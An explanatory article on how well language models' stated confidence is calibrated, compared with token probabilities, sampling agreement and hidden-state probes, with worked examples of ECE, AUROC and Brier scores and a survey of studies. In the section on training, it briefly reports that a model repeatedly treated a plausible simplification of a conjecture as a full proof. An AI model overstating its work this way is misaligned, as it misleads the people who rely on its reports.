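# Calibration of language models' stated probabilities compared with probes on their hidden states

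## What would it mean for a language model's probability to be calibrated?

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. If someone asks the model for the capital of Australia and then asks how sure it is, it may answer "Canberra" and then "95%". A source of probabilities, such as this model, is calibrated if about 95 in 100 of the cases to which it gives 95% turn out true, and likewise for every other figure it gives.

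In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed a score for statements such as "30% chance of rain". Meteorologists had by then argued for half a century over how to grade forecasts, and much of the vocabulary below comes from their field. Language models add two complications that weather forecasters don't face. Researchers can read several numbers off the same model, each of which could arguably be called its probability, and those numbers can be probabilities of different things.

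### Where the number comes from

The most obvious source is the stated probability, a number or word that the model writes in its output. Papers often call it verbalized or verbal confidence. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow each arithmetic answer with a confidence level such as "61%" or "medium". The model produces "61%" by the same process that produces the answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the number is related to how often the model is right.

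A language model computes token probabilities in its output layer as it generates text. For an answer of several tokens, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities, so that long answers do not score low just because they are long. A deeper problem, which Lin and colleagues point out, is that these probabilities are about wording, while a person who says "probably Canberra" is talking about the city. The model's probability is split among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so each may get a small share even if the model almost never gives a different city.

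One way around this is to offer lettered options, so that the whole answer is a single letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. For open questions, they showed the model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true, and measured the probability of "True". Even then, the probability depends on the preceding text. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five models fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

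Sampling agreement is the share of a model's answers that match when it is asked the same question repeatedly. The answers can differ because the software can pick a different token each time. If eight of ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" are "Canberra", the agreement is 0.8. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, measured it with ten answers per question, which took roughly ten times the computation. A model that answers "Sydney" all ten times also gets perfect agreement, so the measure can't distinguish consistent mistakes from knowledge.

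The fourth source is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to estimate, for example, the chance that an answer is right. A hidden state is the long list of numbers the model computes at each layer and token position as it processes text. Training the probe doesn't change the model's own weights. Unlike a stated probability, a probe requires access to the model's internals and a set of examples with known outcomes.

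### What the number is about

A probability can concern the model's own answer ("Canberra is correct") or an event in the world ("it will rain in Canberra tomorrow"). Quiz questions already have settled answers, so all the uncertainty comes from ignorance, and a model that knew every answer would be right to give 100% each time. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) instead uses a US Census survey of about 3.2 million people to build tests in which the information given to the model doesn't settle the outcome. One task is to estimate, from a short description of a person, the probability that their income exceeds $50,000. People who fit the same description earn different amounts, so even the best possible predictor would often give middling probabilities.

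For yes-or-no questions it is easy to convert one kind of number into the other. A model that answers "no" to the rain question and gives that answer 80% has given rain 20%. Open-ended forecasting mixes the two. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied models that name an answer to a question about the future along with a confidence that the answer will prove right. (Events whose outcome nobody knows yet need methods of their own.)

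Kadavath and colleagues make a further distinction within the quiz case. The probability that a particular proposed answer is true is a claim about the world. They also trained models to predict, before any answer was proposed, whether the model would get the question right. That prediction is a claim about the model, so its correct value would be different for a different model facing the same question.

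### Calibration and its error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. A set of confidence values is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

Pr(answer is right, given confidence p) = p.

Of 100 answers at confidence 0.8, then, 80 should be right.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and two forecasters each give a probability that each answer is right. Forecaster A gives every answer 60%. Forecaster B gives 95% to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 25% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. A and B could be any two of the sources above, such as a stated probability and a probe.

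A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. A has a single point, at (0.60, 0.60), which is on the diagonal. B has one point slightly below it, at (0.95, 0.90), where B is overconfident, and one slightly above it, at (0.25, 0.30), where B is underconfident. Brier presented the same comparison in a table for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave rain a probability of 80% or more, it rained half the time.

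Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. The analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − average confidence|,

where the sum runs over the bins, n is the number of answers in a bin and N the total. A's ECE is 0. B is off by 0.05 in both groups, so B's ECE is 0.05.

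A does best by this measure, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of the 100 answers to check, because it gives them all the same probability. Cruz and colleagues note that a forecaster who always gives the overall average is calibrated by definition. Calibration requires only that the probabilities be right on average.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A lacks discrimination, which is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

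The 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones form 2,400 right-wrong pairs. For A, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. For B, 45 of the right answers have the high score and 35 of the wrong ones have the low score, which makes 45 × 35 = 1,575 wins. Another 750 pairs are ties and 75 are losses. Each tie counts as half a win, so B's AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.8125.

AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If B halved every probability, to 47.5% and 12.5%, its AUROC would stay at 0.8125 but its calibration would be much worse. A model can therefore do well on AUROC and badly on ECE, or the reverse, so a comparison that reports only one of them is incomplete.

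The Brier score is sensitive to both. It is the average squared distance between the probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)².

A lower Brier score is better, and zero is perfect. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure. A's squared error is 0.4² on each of 60 right answers and 0.6² on each of 40 wrong ones, an average of 0.24. B's average is 0.1525, and much of it comes from five wrong answers at 95%, each with a squared error of 0.9025.

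Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to report anything but their real estimate, and squared error has this property. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% gives an average squared error of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. ECE lacks this property, since anyone who knows the overall success rate can drive ECE towards zero by reporting that rate for every answer.

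Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Group the answers by the probability they received. Write s for the share right in a group and m for the share right overall. Then

reliability = Σ (n/N) × (p − s)²

resolution = Σ (n/N) × (s − m)²

uncertainty = m × (1 − m).

Reliability is a squared calibration error, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the fraction of answers that were right, so no forecaster can change it.

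| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.05 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.8125 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.1525 |

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, interprets the split by replacing each probability with the success rate observed in its group. For B, 95% becomes 90% and 25% becomes 30%. The Brier score falls from 0.1525 to 0.15, and this drop of 0.0025 is the reliability term. The resolution is 0.09, the difference between 0.15 and the 0.24 that a constant forecast would score. This kind of rescaling, called recalibration, can therefore remove B's calibration error with little effort, but it cannot help A, who has only one group and so nothing to separate.

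The uncertainty term is also the benchmark for the whole score. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful only if its Brier score is below that term. B's 0.1525 is good for a model that gets 60% of its answers right, but poor for one that gets 90% right, because a constant forecast would then score 0.09. Brier scores for two models' confidence in their own answers are hard to compare directly because each model has its own set of right and wrong answers.

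Some real models' stated probabilities resemble forecaster A's. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated probabilities, a probe and sampling agreement on 842 questions, using small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The probe was trained to predict whether sampled answers would disagree, not whether an answer was correct. With ten bins, stated probabilities had the lowest ECE, at 0.033, against 0.034 for the probe and 0.068 for sampling agreement. Sampling agreement had the best resolution, at 0.064, followed by the probe at 0.052 and stated probabilities at 0.032. The Brier score ranked the methods in the same order as resolution, with sampling agreement best at 0.147 and stated probabilities worst at 0.171. The models answered about 28% of the questions correctly, and their stated probabilities, after rescaling, were mostly close to that average.

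### Why the same forecasts can have different ECEs

ECE depends on where the analyst draws the bins. If all 100 of B's answers go into a single bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 60%, so the ECE is 0. The overconfidence in one group cancels the underconfidence in the other. With two bins, the ECE is 0.05 again.

Finer bins create the opposite problem, because each holds few answers and its accuracy is partly luck. If a forecaster's 60% is exactly right in the long run, the observed share of correct answers in a bin of five will still miss 60% by about 17 percentage points on average. With 100 answers in the bin, the average miss is still about 4 points. A's ECE is therefore exactly 0 partly because the example's numbers were chosen for convenience, and B's 0.05 is hardly more than chance would produce. Since ECE adds up absolute gaps, misses in different bins never cancel,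 and chance alone raises it.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, each time with 200 cases and 15 bins of equal width. The computed ECE was systematically well above zero. They also found that bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width, and that the best number of bins grows with the sample. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, so their ECE figures are not quite the same quantity.

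The number of bins can affect a comparison between sources. When Ghosh and colleagues went from ten bins to 15 on the same 842 questions, the ECE of stated probabilities rose from 0.033 to 0.037, while the probe's rose from 0.034 to 0.050. The forecasts were unchanged, but stated probabilities went from nearly tied with the probe to appearing clearly better calibrated.

### A property of a set of cases

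Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines probabilities as calibrated over a given set of events if they add up to the number of those events that occur. Calibration in this sense is about how many events occur, not which ones. Over all 100 answers, A's and B's probabilities each add up to 60. Over the 50 answers that B rated at 95%, B's probabilities add up to 47.5, while 45 of those answers were right.

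Whether a forecaster is calibrated can depend on the set of answers it is tested on. Suppose those 50 answers were about geography and the other 50 about arithmetic. A is perfectly calibrated on all 100, but its probabilities are 30 points too low on geography and 30 points too high on arithmetic. Lin and colleagues included a real forecaster of this kind as a baseline, a constant probability chosen to fit GPT-3's results on addition and subtraction. It was off by 8.5 percentage points on multiplication and division, and by 31.1 on questions with several acceptable answers, which GPT-3 got right far more often.

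A single case belongs to many sets, and its probability can depend on which set is used. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, asks for the risk that a student named Karl will fail a statistics exam. One could use Karl's failure rate on his other exams or the failure rate of other students in statistics. Both are reasonable, and they will usually differ. Adding more detail about Karl does not solve the problem, because the group of people who match him shrinks until only Karl is left. In debates about risk scores, people often infer what a score means for one member of a group from its calibration within that group. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects to this inference for the same reason.

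Dawid proposes instead to judge probabilities against outcomes, without referring to "true probabilities". So if a language model gives 95% to the answer "Canberra", nobody can show that 95% was the correct figure. The answer is right, and 100% would have scored slightly better on that one question. An evaluator can check only how often the model's 95% answers are right over a chosen set of questions.

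## Are the probabilities that models state well calibrated?

The probabilities that models state are usually not well calibrated. In most tests, they are higher than the share of answers that are right, and the gap is widest on hard questions. On easy questions, several current models state probabilities that are too low. The gap also depends on how researchers ask for the number, so a result from one prompt doesn't reliably predict the same model's calibration under another.

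### Early results, 2022 to 2023

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions to follow each of its answers with its average accuracy on that type of question. If it got 30% of three-digit subtractions right, for instance, the training text had "30%" after every one of them. The training carried over unreliably to new kinds of question. On questions with several acceptable answers, the stated probabilities missed the actual accuracy by 16.4 percentage points on average, about half the error of a baseline that always states the same probability. On multiplication and division, they missed by 19.0 points, more than twice the baseline's error.

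By 2023, chat models could state probabilities without special training. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five of them on three sets of factual questions. Many developers did not release token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from how often ten sampled answers to each question agreed, and compared the stated probabilities with those estimates. GPT-4's stated probabilities had a lower ECE than the sampling estimates on trivia (0.024 against 0.078), science exam questions (0.201 against 0.219) and questions about common misconceptions (0.350 against 0.445). When the researchers asked GPT-4 for four guesses with a probability for each and kept the most probable one, its ECE on the science questions fell to 0.056. However, Claude 1's stated probabilities did worse than sampling on the science questions.

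Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that models' stated confidence was often too high, though calibration tended to improve as models became more capable. In their tests, agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence. This seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues' result.

### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

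In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) registered their analysis plan in advance and put six sets of questions to 11 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models gave their preferred answer a probability of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where the models did much better.

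Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise without any general tendency to overstate confidence. If confidence responds only partly to difficulty, it will be too high when accuracy drops and too low when accuracy rises. In the extreme case, confidence doesn't respond to difficulty at all, as with Forecaster A, who gave every answer 60%.

Hard and easy questions usually also differ in subject, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval in which only the difficulty changes. The model reads a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which they will die, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability. With a margin of one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, when the correct figure was 9.6%.

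### Newer models

Some newer models do considerably better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions about spatial puzzles, precise calculations, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident in all four categories.

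These Brier scores partly reflect accuracy. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, almost the same as the two best models, but answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each had stated their own overall success rate as the probability for every answer, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer's actual score was better than this by about 0.10, and Gemini's by about 0.04. By that measure, the volunteer was much better at judging which of their answers were right, although one person is weak evidence of how models compare with people.

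*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) includes a quiz in which models read values off charts, with 34 questions in three variants each.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 89.9% | 96.1% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Grok-4.6 (xAI) | 88.7% | 94.1% |
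| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 97.8% | 84.3% |

Four of the six models were underconfident. GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated, but the quiz was so easy that a model would look calibrated if it stated 98% for every question. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same average confidence but was wrong about one time in six. Sánchez also had models search a folder of financial documents for answers. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 82.9% correctly, even when the folder held only the relevant documents. Sánchez describes the models as equally confident in right and wrong answers on this task. That test had only 41 questions, and an audit of its automatic grader showed that several of the paper's conclusions depended on how the grader matched answers.

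The largest overconfidence appeared on problems that nobody had solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They later removed 13 entries because someone had already solved the problem or the statement was faulty. Over about three weeks, the model settled nine of the remaining 87, with computer-checked proofs. Its average stated probability was 61.7%, but its success rate was 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50% every time.

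The order of the probabilities was still informative. The model settled three of the eight problems it rated between 80% and 89%, but only two of the 42 it rated between 50% and 59%. The AUROC was 0.714, though this figure is imprecise because there were only nine successes. The design also made overconfidence likely, because the model chose problems for which its own estimate was high, and choosing this way favors problems whose probabilities it overestimated.

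Developers have since replaced the models in these tests with newer ones. The public leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, ranks models by accuracy and also reports their calibration error. Scale AI, a data company, computes this error from each model's stated confidence. It squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE.

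### Before and after answering

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities that models state before attempting factual, logical and mathematical questions with those they state after answering. Kale first told the model not to solve the problem, but to consider how many steps it would take and what could go wrong. After the model answered, Kale asked it how likely that answer was to be right.

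| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Factual | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Factual | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

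Models' stated confidence was mostly better when they gave it after answering rather than before. The clearest case is Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics. Its estimates before answering predicted which problems it would get right no better than chance, while its estimates afterward were good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Working through a problem can reveal a difficulty that isn't apparent from the question. Recalling a fact involves fewer steps, and the changes on factual questions are small enough to be noise. On logic, Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimates after answering were better calibrated but worse at ranking its answers.

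Kale selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the total. As a result, the ECEs in the table do not show how far off these models would be in ordinary use. For example, a model that gets 95% of a question set right and states 95% every time is perfectly calibrated on the full set, but its ECE is at least 0.30 on a selection in which at most 65% of its answers are right. AUROC does not have this problem, because it does not depend on the proportion of right answers. The table is still a fair comparison of confidence before and after answering, because both columns use the same questions.

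Five smaller open models did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on most of these measures. Even after the models had answered, their ECEs ranged from 0.22 to 0.39 and their AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.71.

### How the number depends on the way of asking

If a stated probability reflected a stable estimate inside the model, different ways of asking should produce similar rankings of the same answers. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on their five Qwen2.5 models with three prompts. The first asked for a number from 0 to 100, and the second for one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". The third let the model answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing.

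The criterion, set before the test, was a rank correlation of at least 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. All three correlations were lower: 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and the decision to answer, and −0.069 between numbers and the decision to answer.

Part of the reason is that the stated probabilities hardly varied. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, which limited how well they could rank the answers. The models' stated probabilities also conflicted with their decisions to answer or pass. A right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost two, so answering has a positive expected score when the probability of being right is above two thirds. A model that is at least 90% sure should therefore always answer, but the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they had stated 90 or more.

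These are small models, with at most 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but stated confidence clusters near the maximum in more than one model family. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Google's Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and got 57.2% of them right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

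The wording of an answer can also affect the probability a model states. Kim and Kang chose answers, inserted them into the prompt, and had their five models write only the probability. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings of the answer, replacing the first listed alias with the dataset's standard form raised the stated probability by 11.4 percentage points on average, although both were correct. Replacing a plausible wrong answer with the right one raised it by only 5.6 points. The models gave the wrong answer a higher probability in 22% of these right-wrong pairs and gave both answers the same probability in 46%.

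On questions they had got wrong, the models also gave their own wrong answer a probability 4.4 points higher than another model's wrong answer, though the prompt did not say where either answer came from. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that chat models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's.

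This sensitivity makes it hard to say whether stated probabilities are better than token probabilities. Across Kim and Kang's 20 combinations of model and dataset, stated probabilities had an average ECE of 0.433 and an AUROC of 0.702. For the same answers, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.568 when the researchers read them after the bare question and 0.757 when they read them after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated probabilities therefore ranked answers better than token probabilities in the first context and worse in the second. The average ECE of token probabilities was nearly the same in both contexts, but in eight of the 20 combinations the context changed whether stated or token probabilities had the lower ECE. Some of the disagreement among earlier studies may come from choices like this.

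### Words such as "likely"

Models can state probabilities in words, as people usually do, instead of numbers. Tian and colleagues let models choose from phrases such as "almost certain" and converted these to numbers using a survey of 123 people. With GPT-4, phrases had a higher ECE than numbers on trivia (0.051 against 0.024) but a lower one on science questions (0.148 against 0.201), so neither format was clearly better.

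*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether the words models use for a probability match the probability they are given. Each prompt contained 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood, and the model chose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for the same estimates, and its choices differed from the values that experts attach to those phrases by 0.08 on average. Most of the other eight models differed by 0.24 to 0.41 and tended to overstate the likelihood.

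In a separate question, models had to say how certain the estimates were, given their spread. Even GPT-5.4 mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the spread. The study tests how well models translate numbers into words, and a model could do this perfectly and still be wrong about how often its own answers are right.

### What training does to stated confidence

Developers train a base model to predict text, then turn it into a chat model by training it to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. Tian and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 70B before and after the preference training and found that this training generally made the model's token probabilities less well calibrated. A likely reason is that the training rewards the preferred answer, which concentrates probability on one answer instead of spreading it in proportion to each answer's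 chance of being right.

That result concerns token probabilities, and the same researchers found that the numbers chat models state are often better calibrated. The effect of chat tuning on stated numbers is harder to measure, because base models are poor at stating them. Ghosh and colleagues planned to compare the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B, but the base version used almost only the labels "certain" and "no idea". That was too few labels for the comparison under the rules they had set in advance.

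Evidence that calibration is better in reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, is mixed but mostly favourable. On LifeEval, the five reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for six chat models, with almost the same accuracy. Their confidence also tracked difficulty more closely. For each point of added difficulty, overconfidence grew by 0.17 points in reasoning models and 0.73 in chat models, where a value of 1 would mean, roughly, that confidence did not change with difficulty. The prompt told all 11 models to reason step by step, so written reasoning alone cannot explain the gap. The two groups also differ in other ways, including age and size.

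GPT-5 allows a cleaner comparison because the same model can run at different levels of reasoning effort. In *ConfidenceBench*, its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. More reasoning improved the score only up to the standard setting, and some of that gain may come from better answers rather than better confidence estimates.

Tian and colleagues, however, found that asking chat models to write out their reasoning did not improve the calibration of their stated probabilities. AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues (cited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues), showed that training models to reason can make them worse at declining unanswerable questions. Khaitan and colleagues also report that, on the failed conjectures, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra repeatedly treated a plausible simplification of the problem as if it were a full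 proof.

Many reasoning models learn from rewards that depend only on whether the final answer is right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model earns as much for stating "55%" as for stating "95%". It also has no reason to pass, since an answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average and passing earns nothing. Such rewards don't correct overconfidence and could let it grow. Yet DeepSeek-R1, which was trained largely in this way, had an ECE of 0.031 on LifeEval, compared with 0.124 for the same company's chat model, DeepSeek-V3. LifeEval may be a favourable case, because the age and margin in each question indicate how hard it is. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to compare one model's stated probabilities before and after this training, on the same questions and with the same prompt.

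## How does a probe turn hidden states into a probability?

A probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers fit the weights to answers that the model has already given and someone has graded.

### Fitting the weights

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, built a probe for Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-14B. They had the model answer about 10,000 trivia questions and used a larger model to grade each answer as right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). In a check of 200 grades, they found one error. For each answer, they saved the hidden state at one layer and one token, a list of 5,120 numbers. The probe turns this list, h, into a probability:

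p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the sum of each number times its weight, and b is a constant called the intercept. The sigmoid function σ converts the total, w·h + b, to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%.

A computer then searches for the w and b that give the lowest average loss on the training answers, where the loss on each answer is

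−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

The probe's loss, cross-entropy, is 0.11 if it gives an answer a 90% probability of being right and the answer is right, and 2.30 if the answer is wrong. Like the Brier score, this loss is lowest on average when the probe's probability equals the real one. Xi and colleagues add a penalty equal to the sum of the squared weights divided by a constant C, so a smaller C keeps the weights closer to zero.

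They repeated the fit for all 40 layers and 11 values of C, chose the probe that did best on a separate set of validation questions, and tested it on questions they hadn't used to fit or choose it. The new questions are needed because the best of several hundred probes does well on the validation set partly by luck.

A simpler method calculates the weights without a search. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) averaged the hidden states for questions that a model got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as w. About 160 graded questions gave solid results, and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540. This method produces a score rather than a probability, so researchers can compute its AUROC but must rescale the score before computing its ECE.

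### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, each 0 or 1, and a model has answered ten training questions in each of the four possible states. The table gives two sets of results. Without a penalty, both sets have the same best fit, w = (1.39, 1.39) and b = −1.39.

| Hidden state | w·h + b | Probe's probability | Right answers, first set | Right answers, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
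| (0, 0) | −1.39 | 20% | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 50% | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 50% | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| (1, 1) | 1.39 | 80% | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The probe is perfectly calibrated on the first set but 10 percentage points off in every row of the second, so its ECE there is 0.10. Its weights are still the best available, because no weighted sum of the two numbers can reproduce the second pattern.

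### Why the average comes out right

The probe's probabilities add up to 20 in the example, and the model got 20 answers right in both sets. This follows from the way the fit works. If b rises slightly, the loss on each answer changes in proportion to p − y. At the best fit, no small change in b can reduce the total loss, so these differences must cancel:

Σ (p − y) = 0.

The average prediction on the training data therefore equals the share of right answers, or base rate. *Probability calibration*, a page in the manual for the scikit-learn programming library, describes this "balance property" for fits without a penalty. It also holds for Xi and colleagues' probe, because their penalty applies only to the weights w and not to the bias b.

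Without a penalty, a similar condition holds for each weight. In the example, the probabilities for the 20 questions whose first number is 1 add up to 13, and the model got 13 of them right. Such totals should also roughly match on new questions from the same source.

They are still compatible with poor calibration, as the second set shows. Forecaster A, who gave every answer 60%, also has the balance property. A strong enough penalty makes any probe behave like Forecaster A, because it shrinks the weights to zero and the probe then gives every answer the base rate.

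Too weak a penalty makes a probe overconfident. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that this kind of fit, without a penalty, is overconfident even on idealised data that follow the probe's formula exactly. The overconfidence is roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of training examples, as long as that ratio is small. Xi and colleagues' probe has 5,120 weights and about 10,000 examples, so its ratio, about 0.5, is not small. When the weights outnumber the examples, the fit can usually separate right from wrong training answers perfectly, and it then pushes every probability towards 0 or 1. The average probability on the training data is still correct, but the probe will be badly overconfident on new questions.

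The balance property also isn't guaranteed to hold when the questions change. If harder questions produced the same four hidden states and the model got only 10 of 40 right, the probe in the example would still predict 50% on average. Real hidden states usually change along with the questions, which can help the probe stay calibrated. Qwen3-14B got 73% of the trivia questions right but only 27% of those in EntityQuestions, another factual set, and the trivia-trained probe had an ECE of just 0.014 there. That low error was partly luck, since 40 versions of the probe scored almost the same on the validation questions and the worst of them had an ECE of 0.079 on EntityQuestions. On a set of mathematics problems, the chosen probe could still rank answers, but its probabilities no longer matched how often the answers were right.

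### Reading more than one token

The probes described so far use the hidden state at a single token. Sarfati and colleagues instead combined the hidden states h₁ to h_N of all N tokens up to a given point, and compared three ways of doing so.

Mean pooling: (1/N) Σ hᵢ

Attention pooling: Σ aᵢhᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

Covariance pooling: (1/N) Σ (Lᵀhᵢ)(Rᵀhᵢ)ᵀ

Mean pooling gives every token equal weight. Attention pooling learns a vector q and gives more weight to tokens whose hidden states match it. Covariance pooling learns two matrices, L and R, which each compress a hidden state to k numbers. For each token, it multiplies every number from L by every number from R, then averages these products over the tokens to get a k-by-k table. All three methods end with a weighted sum and a sigmoid, as before.

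Covariance pooling can detect patterns that mean pooling loses. Suppose one text has the hidden states (1, 1) and (0, 0), and another has (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both have the mean (0.5, 0.5), but the average product of the two numbers in each state is 0.5 for the first text and 0 for the second.

Sarfati and colleagues trained these probes with cross-entropy on a forecasting model's answers and kept the version with the lowest loss on validation questions. The attention probes ranked answers well but remained overconfident, while the covariance probes ranked them about as well and were much better calibrated. So a probe trained with cross-entropy is not always calibrated, even on data similar to its training data.

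### Which layer to read

The signal is usually strongest in the middle layers of the network or somewhat later. Xi and colleagues got the best calibration and ranking about 60% to 65% of the way through. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, ranking improved up to about the midpoint and then levelled off. Kale found that calibration often got worse again in the final layers.

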